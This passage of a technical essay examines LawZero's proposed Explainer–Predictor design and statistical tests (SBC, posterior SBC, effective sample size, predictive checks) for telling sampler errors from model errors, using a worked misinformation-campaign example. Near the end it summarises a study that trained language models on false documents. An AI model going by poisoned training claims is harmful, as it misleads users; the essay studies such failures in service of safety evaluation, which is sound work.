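A real network would receive different wording for the two questions and could learn to separate them. If it didn't, its error would go in the direction the extreme case shows, because most training records are assertions.

### The Explainer and the Predictor

The 2025 proposal has a world model and an inference machine. The 2026 design instead has an Explainer and a Predictor, and neither is a finished generative model that engineers could inspect separately. To answer a query with their help, the system works as follows:

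1. The Explainer proposes a small set of latent statements that might matter. It can also propose a structure for them, such as a chain in which each statement's probability depends on the earlier ones.
2. The Predictor gives these statements probabilities, and a program uses them to draw each statement as true or false.
3. The Predictor estimates the answer to the query, given those draws.
4. The program repeats this with other sets of statements and averages the answers.

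The Explainer's proposals also determine which unobserved statements the Predictor is trained on. Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer a device for computational efficiency, "not an independent source of truth".

The Predictor is trained to match a posterior defined by a prior and a fixed dataset. In principle, this satisfies the requirement for a fixed model, because the Predictor's errors can't change the prior or the dataset. But nobody can compute this posterior directly, and during training the Predictor supplies the probabilities of the unobserved statements. The paper requires an objective that is zero only at the posterior but doesn't give a complete formula for one. Without that formula, we can't tell how much the Predictor's errors would affect its own training signal.

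Leaving out a latent statement does no harm if the Predictor is exact. By the law of total probability, averaging its predictions over "campaign" and "no campaign" gives the same 0.607 as querying it directly. The Explainer matters because real predictors are not exact and may need the intermediate step.

Suppose that, unless someone mentions a campaign, the Predictor treats each source as separate evidence. Even if it knows exactly how often each source asserts true and false claims, it will answer 0.787, like the recipe without campaigns that used track records. If the Explainer proposes a campaign in one set out of ten, and the Predictor answers correctly in those cases, the average is

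0.1 × 0.607 + 0.9 × 0.787 = 0.769

This average depends on how often the Explainer mentions a campaign, which has nothing to do with the probability that one exists. LawZero's rule requires the Explainer to propose "the claim is true", but doesn't require it to propose a campaign.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the search for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter. The searcher can measure the height of any spot but would have to visit every spot to be sure of finding every mountain. The paper suggests giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates, so that it at least doesn't overlook ideas people have already had.

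### What a builder can enforce

Keeping the model fixed is the easiest condition to enforce. Engineers can prevent the sampler's training from updating the model and store the model's parameters separately. A fixed model can't learn from new data, but engineers can train a sampler for one version of the model, revise the model, and then train the sampler again. The revision must not treat the sampler's proposals as correct. For small problems, enumeration or a long MCMC run can supply the posterior. For larger ones, importance weights can correct the sampler's proposals, as long as the sampler proposes each important explanation at least some of the time.

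The 2025 proposal makes this harder because it may use the inference machine to judge the theories themselves. Builders could at least use one sampler to learn the model and another to answer users. *Decision-Making with Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* recommends separate samplers for a related reason: a sampler that works well for fitting a model may work badly for making decisions.

Separate weights and a random start are also design choices. They require more computing power and discard much of what a language model has already learned. A builder who can't accept these drawbacks can start from weights trained on text, but then has less reason to assume that any remaining shortcut comes from the generative model.

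Builders can require particular explanations too. Alongside LawZero's rule about truth, a second rule could require the Explainer to consider a common origin whenever several sources agree. In the example, every set would then include a campaign, instead of one in ten, and the answer would fall from 0.769 to 0.607. Builders could also require copying, satire and a mistake in a shared reference work, but they can't require an explanation that nobody has thought of.

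No design choice can guarantee that the sampler reaches the optimum. More training and a larger network reduce the error on average, and a program can refine the sampler's answer separately for each important query. Cremer and colleagues measured the amortization gap this way, and on photographs the refinement removed about 37 of the simple sampler's 52 nats of error. The ten-source example has only four explanations to compare, so a program could calculate their joint weights and replace the simple network's 0.71 with the exact 0.450. With a world model, the program could compare only the explanations that had been proposed.

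## Testing a trained sampler and locating its errors

A user who gets the answer 0.947 after three assertions can't tell what went wrong, because two different faults can produce it. The sampler may be perfect for the recipe without campaigns, in which case an engineer has to rewrite the generative model. Or the sampler may be for the full recipe but draw t and b independently and have almost lost the explanation "false, with a campaign" (the collapsed sampler). Then the model is fine and the sampler needs replacing. Deciding what to repair takes both tests that compare a sampler with its own model and tests that compare the model with the world.

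### Checking the sampler against its model

On a small case, a program can compare the sampler's answer with the exact posterior. The exact posterior under the full recipe is 0.607, so if the sampler answers 0.947, the error must be in the sampler. The same answer passes if the recipe leaves out campaigns, because the exact posterior is then 0.947.

A world model has too many possible explanations to enumerate, but engineers can still build small test cases with the structure that worries them, such as one claim, a few sources and a campaign that could be their common cause. A failure on such a case proves that the sampler has an error. A pass is weaker evidence, because a sampler that considers the campaign when there are four explanations may not do so when there are millions.

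For larger cases, a common check uses importance weights (joint weight divided by the sampler's probability), which are all equal for a perfect sampler. The usual summary is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where the sums run over the weights w of the sampler's draws. It equals the number of draws when all the ratios are equal, and falls toward one when a single draw dominates. The collapsed sampler has these ratios:

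| Explanation | Joint weight | Sampler's probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, no campaign | 0.2829 | 0.896 | 0.32 |
| True, with a campaign | 0.0120 | 0.052 | 0.23 |
| False, with a campaign | 0.1800 | 0.003 | 63 |
| False, no campaign | 0.0113 | 0.050 | 0.23 |

In the long run, the sampler's effective sample size is 2% of the number of draws. But in 100 draws, there is a 75% chance that it never proposes "false, with a campaign". When that happens, the ratios for the draws it does make are nearly equal, so the effective sample size appears to be 99%. Reweighting those draws makes the answer worse, moving it from 0.947 to 0.963.

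If the missing explanation turns up once in the 100 draws, it receives about two-thirds of the total weight, and the effective sample size drops to about two draws. The reweighted answer falls to 0.31, which is wrong in the other direction, but the engineer can now tell that something is wrong. It takes about 1,040 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing the explanation at least once. A low effective sample size is therefore good evidence of a fault, but the sampler may still be missing explanations when the effective sample size is high.

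An engineer who already suspects a campaign can test that explanation without waiting for the sampler to propose it. A program can directly calculate the ratio for "false, with a campaign", which is about 200 times the ratio for "true, no campaign". With the recipe that leaves out campaigns, the engineer would find no variable to set and would see that the model is missing one.

An engineer who doesn't suspect a particular error can draw explanations from the generative model and use the sleep-phase loss as a test, however they trained the sampler. About 180 of 1,000 generated cases are false claims with a campaign behind them, but the collapsed sampler predicts one or two.

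The collapsed sampler's average loss on the cases with three assertions is 2.37 nats, compared with 0.86 for the exact posterior. Engineers usually don't know the exact posterior's loss, but they can detect this failure without it, because the sampler does worse than giving all four explanations equal probability, which has a loss of 1.39 nats. The test also requires very few cases, since ten generated cases with three assertions include the neglected explanation 99% of the time.

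### Simulation-based calibration

Statisticians have a standard test built on the same idea, which needs only the sampler's draws and not their probabilities. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe the procedure (SBC for short):

1. Draw a hidden value from the prior.
2. Generate an observation from that value.
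3. Run the sampler on the observation to get L draws.
4. Count how many of the draws are smaller than the original hidden value. This count, from 0 to L, is its rank.
5. Repeat with many generated cases and plot how often each rank occurs.

If the sampler matches the posterior, the original value is like another of its draws, so every rank is equally likely. The shape of the plot helps diagnose a failure. Too many ranks at both ends mean the sampler's distributions are too narrow on average. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are shifted up or down.

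The test must be repeated on many generated cases because one case can make a good sampler look bad or a bad one look good. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that a single hidden value falls outside a correct 95% interval 5% of the time, and that Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on average over the prior. Repeating the test can be slow with MCMC, but an amortized sampler can process all the cases in seconds.

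For a yes-or-no variable such as t, many values tie, and a program can break the ties at random. With one draw per case, the test reduces to a comparison of averages. Over all generated cases, the sampler should propose "true" 40% of the time, because that is the prior. The collapsed sampler is exact when fewer than three sources assert the claim, since that rules out a campaign. After three assertions, it proposes "true" far too often, which raises its overall average to 56.6%, so it fails the test.

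Coverage tests check whether a sampler's 90% intervals contain the hidden value in 90% of generated cases. The equivalent test for t collects the cases in which the sampler outputs 0.947 and counts how many of the claims are true. With the full recipe, only 61% are true.

Averages can hide errors that cancel. The simple network from the ten-source example gives a probability of truth that is too high after ten assertions and too low after nine. Yet its average answer is exactly 0.4, the same as the average outcome, because fitting a logistic curve with an intercept makes the two match. Counting true claims separately for each answer the network gives reveals both errors.

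A sampler that ignores the sources can pass even that test. If it always answers 0.4, then 40% of the claims in its only group are true, and its ranks for t are also uniform. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) examines how the choice of quantity to rank affects what the test can detect. One of its remedies is to rank the likelihood, the probability of the observation under each explanation. After three assertions, the hidden facts that produced the observation have a higher likelihood than a draw from the prior in 56% of cases and a lower one in 13%. With an exact sampler, higher and lower likelihoods would be equally common.

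*From Mice to Trains* (2026), which applies amortized inference to graph data, reports two measures besides calibration. Posterior contraction measures how much the observations narrow the uncertainty, and recovery measures how well the sampler's summaries match the hidden values. A sampler that always returns the prior does badly on both.

None of these measures can detect a wrong generative model, because the same model generates the test cases and defines the correct answers. Talts and colleagues say that SBC checks only the computation and can't guarantee that the model is rich enough to capture the truth. In cases generated by the recipe without campaigns, 94.7% of the claims with three assertions are true. A sampler that answers 0.947 for that recipe passes every test described so far except the attempt to score a campaign by hand.

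### Calibration near the observed data

Ordinary SBC also mostly tests the kinds of cases the prior generates most often. With thirty sources, the recipe produces exactly twenty assertions about once in 6,500 cases, so a test with 500 cases has only a 7% chance of including one. If the real observation has twenty assertions, the test provides almost no information about the answer the user will get.

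*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) applies the test near a real observation. The sampler first draws hidden values given that observation. For each draw, a program generates new data, and the sampler runs again on the real and new data combined. The first posterior acts as the prior for this second run, and the program ranks each original draw among the new ones. If the inference is exact, these ranks are uniform too.

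The first test of posterior SBC used MCMC on a model of 50 groups with five measurements each, written in two mathematically equivalent ways. Ordinary SBC found no problem with either version after 500 repetitions, but posterior SBC found clear problems with one version on one dataset and with the other version on another. For a model of hare and lynx populations, ordinary SBC suggested a problem, but posterior SBC found none near the historical data, so the modelers had no reason to fix it. Posterior SBC was also faster, taking 2.5 hours for 500 repetitions, while ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours for 250.

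In their third case, the most relevant here, they trained amortized samplers for two models that combine people's decisions with measurements of brain activity. Both samplers passed ordinary SBC, but posterior SBC on two real datasets revealed a minor problem with the first sampler on one dataset. The second was badly miscalibrated on both datasets for one parameter, the average time the brain takes to encode what the eyes see.

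The combined data in this test are usually twice as large as the original, so the network has to be accurate at both sizes. Säilynoja and colleagues suggest using only part of the real data for the first posterior if this is a concern. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes a related proposal by Fazio and colleagues, who add small portions of real or simulated data to make SBC more stable.

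Posterior SBC is poor at detecting the collapsed sampler, however. Suppose the program generates a fourth source for each of the sampler's draws, and this source asserts the claim in 87.6% of cases. A sampler that has collapsed in the same way gives 0.981 after four assertions and 0.781 if the fourth source is silent. The average is 0.956, close to the original 0.947. With 500 repetitions, a difference this small is about the size of the random error.

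Säilynoja and colleagues consider it very unlikely that biased inference would remain consistent as data are added, though they describe the test as necessary but not sufficient. In this example, biased inference comes close to remaining consistent because the sampler being tested also supplies the hidden facts, and it draws "false, with a campaign" only 0.3% of the time. A perfect sampler for the recipe without campaigns passes exactly, since its average remains 0.947.

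### Refitting the sampler

Another way to locate an error is to freeze the generative model and retrain the sampler. Zhang and colleagues did this with an autoencoder for handwritten digits whose performance on test images was getting worse as training continued. When they retrained the inference network on the test images, performance was nearly stable throughout, so most of the decline had come from the inference network rather than the generative model.

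In the running example, the collapsed sampler stays at 0.947 if the engineer refits it by training it further, but restarting from the suspicious position gives 0.113. The model and articles are the same in both cases, so the difference shows that the sampler is at fault.

Every restart gives 0.947 with the recipe that leaves out campaigns. But agreement between restarts doesn't prove that the sampler is right, since several runs can all miss the same explanation. Refitting also takes far more computation than a single pass through the network, so it suits spot checks and important queries better than routine use.

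### Checking the model against real text

A predictive check compares what a model generates with what people wrote. Suppose real articles follow the full recipe. The table compares the full recipe with two that leave out campaigns. One keeps the original rates at which independent sources assert true and false claims, and the other uses the rates from the sources' track records.

| Recipe | A given source asserts | All three assert | A fourth then asserts | Claim is true after three |
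|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.667 | 0.486 | 0.926 | 0.607 |
| No campaigns, original rates | 0.540 | 0.308 | 0.868 | 0.947 |
| No campaigns, track-record rates | 0.667 | 0.374 | 0.819 | 0.787 |

In 1,000 real records, about 486 will show three assertions. The second recipe predicts 308, with a typical random error of about 15, so the check easily detects the mismatch. The recipe's forecast for a fourth source is also wrong, but detecting that reliably takes a few hundred records in which the first three sources agree.

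The third recipe shows why the choice of statistic matters. It gets every source's overall rate right but not how often the sources agree, so checking each source separately will not reveal the fault. Engineers who worry about coordination therefore have to check agreement, ideally among many sources.

The first two columns of probabilities come from the recipe without a sampler, so a mismatch there points to the model. The forecast for a fourth source also depends on the sampler if the program uses one to make it. With the full recipe, the collapsed sampler forecasts 0.876 instead of 0.926. An engineer who saw only that mismatch might start rewriting a correct model, so it is safer to check the recipe's own frequencies first.

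Predictive checks can also be too lenient when they reuse the data used to fit the model. Säilynoja and colleagues raise this problem for posterior predictive checks, which compare an observation with predictions based on that same observation. In an extreme case, the fitted model without campaigns reproduced every three-source frequency exactly and still gave a 0.975 probability of truth. Checking it against sources left out of the fit hardly helps with a fourth source but helps much more with ten.

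### Same text, different truth

Some faults cannot be detected from text, because two models can predict text equally well but assign different probabilities to a claim being true. Suppose an engineer changes the full recipe only so that every claim backed by a campaign is true. The changed recipe still gives a probability of 0.486 for three assertions and 0.926 for a fourth, but its probability that the claim is true after three assertions is 0.977. The engineer cannot use predictive checks to determine which recipe is right, however much text they collect.

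Verified outcomes can distinguish the full recipe from the changed one. Suppose investigators check whether 20 past claims that all three sources asserted were true. The full recipe predicts that about 12 are true, while the changed recipe predicts 19 or 20. The investigators need evidence from other sources, and they should choose the claims at random, because choosing only claims that are easy to settle may leave out most of the campaigns.

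This test also catches both systems that answer 0.947, since each predicts about 19 true claims. It measures total error, so it doesn't show whether the sampler or the model is at fault. Enumerating small cases, or testing on hidden facts generated by the model, can then show whether the sampler agrees with its model. If it does, the remaining error comes from the model.

### The tests LawZero proposes

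Bengio and colleagues suggest behavioral tests for their design in a passage they label Remark 4.12. The tests address Assumptions 4.10 and 4.11. For the first, on the central role of facts, they suggest reading samples from the Explainer and comparing answers to factual and attributed queries about the same claim in different contexts. For the second, on the intended meaning of statements, they suggest pairs of queries that differ in one respect. In the running example, the tests could look like this:

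- **Factual and attributed wording.** "The claim is true" should get 0.607, and "a fourth source will assert the claim" should get 0.926. A network that gives both the same probability has confused them.
- **Paraphrase and translation.** Rewording the claim, or asking in another language, should still give 0.607.
- **Contradiction.** "The claim is false" should get 0.393.
- **Entailment.** "The claim is true and there was a campaign" can't be more probable than "the claim is true".
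- **Transfer between subjects.** Testers use factual wording for kinds of statement that appeared in training mostly as things people said, such as claims about politics.

The first four tests are easy to run and don't require anyone to know whether the claim is true. They check whether the network has come to treat factual wording as meaning "people say so". But a network with the wrong model of why sources agree could pass all four. For example, it could assign probability 0.947 to the claim, 0.053 to its negation and 0.868 to a fourth assertion. These answers are coherent and distinguish truth from assertion. The transfer test could expose the error if testers scored the answers against verified outcomes.

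Reading the Explainer's samples could expose it too, if the reader notices that campaigns never appear. This is harder when proposals are rare. If the Explainer mentions a campaign in one set of statements out of ten, a reader who looks at 20 sets has a 12% chance of seeing no campaigns.

LawZero has not published results for any of these tests, and none of the papers on its research page reported any as of late November 2026. Bengio and colleagues list stress-testing of their semantic assumptions as future work. An experimental paper on the page instead studies whether language models can detect disturbances to their own activations. The system is still in development. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that it would use computing resources donated by NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero plans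 to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

Experiments on ordinary language models suggest that direct questions may not be enough. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) trained eight models on documents containing false claims and compared them with models trained on matching truthful documents. When asked directly, the eight models gave the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. In a game called Guess the Capital, where a fixed program converted factual answers into a scored choice of card, training on the false documents raised the rate of false choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

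A correct factual answer also didn't guarantee a correct decision. Likewise, a Predictor could answer the paired queries correctly while a system built on it still acts on claims in the sources, so testers would have to check the system's decisions separately.

The table shows which tests catch each of three faults in the running example. The paired queries catch none of them because they test for a different fault, in which the network answers a question about truth as if it were about assertions.

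| Test | Sampler has lost "false, with a campaign" | Model leaves out campaigns | Model is wrong about how many campaign-backed claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration on small cases | Yes | No | No |
| Effective sample size from 100 of the sampler's draws | 25% of the time | No | No |
| Scoring a suspected explanation by hand | Yes | Yes, if someone thinks of campaigns | No |
| Scoring hidden facts generated by the model | Yes | No | No |
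| SBC and coverage over the prior | Yes | No | No |
| Posterior SBC | Barely | No | No |
| Refitting from several starting points | Yes, if the runs disagree | No | No |
| The model's own frequencies against real text | No | Yes, if the check covers agreement | No |
| Paired factual and attributed queries | No | No | No |
| Verified outcomes | Yes, without locating the fault | Yes, without locating the fault | Yes, without locating the fault |
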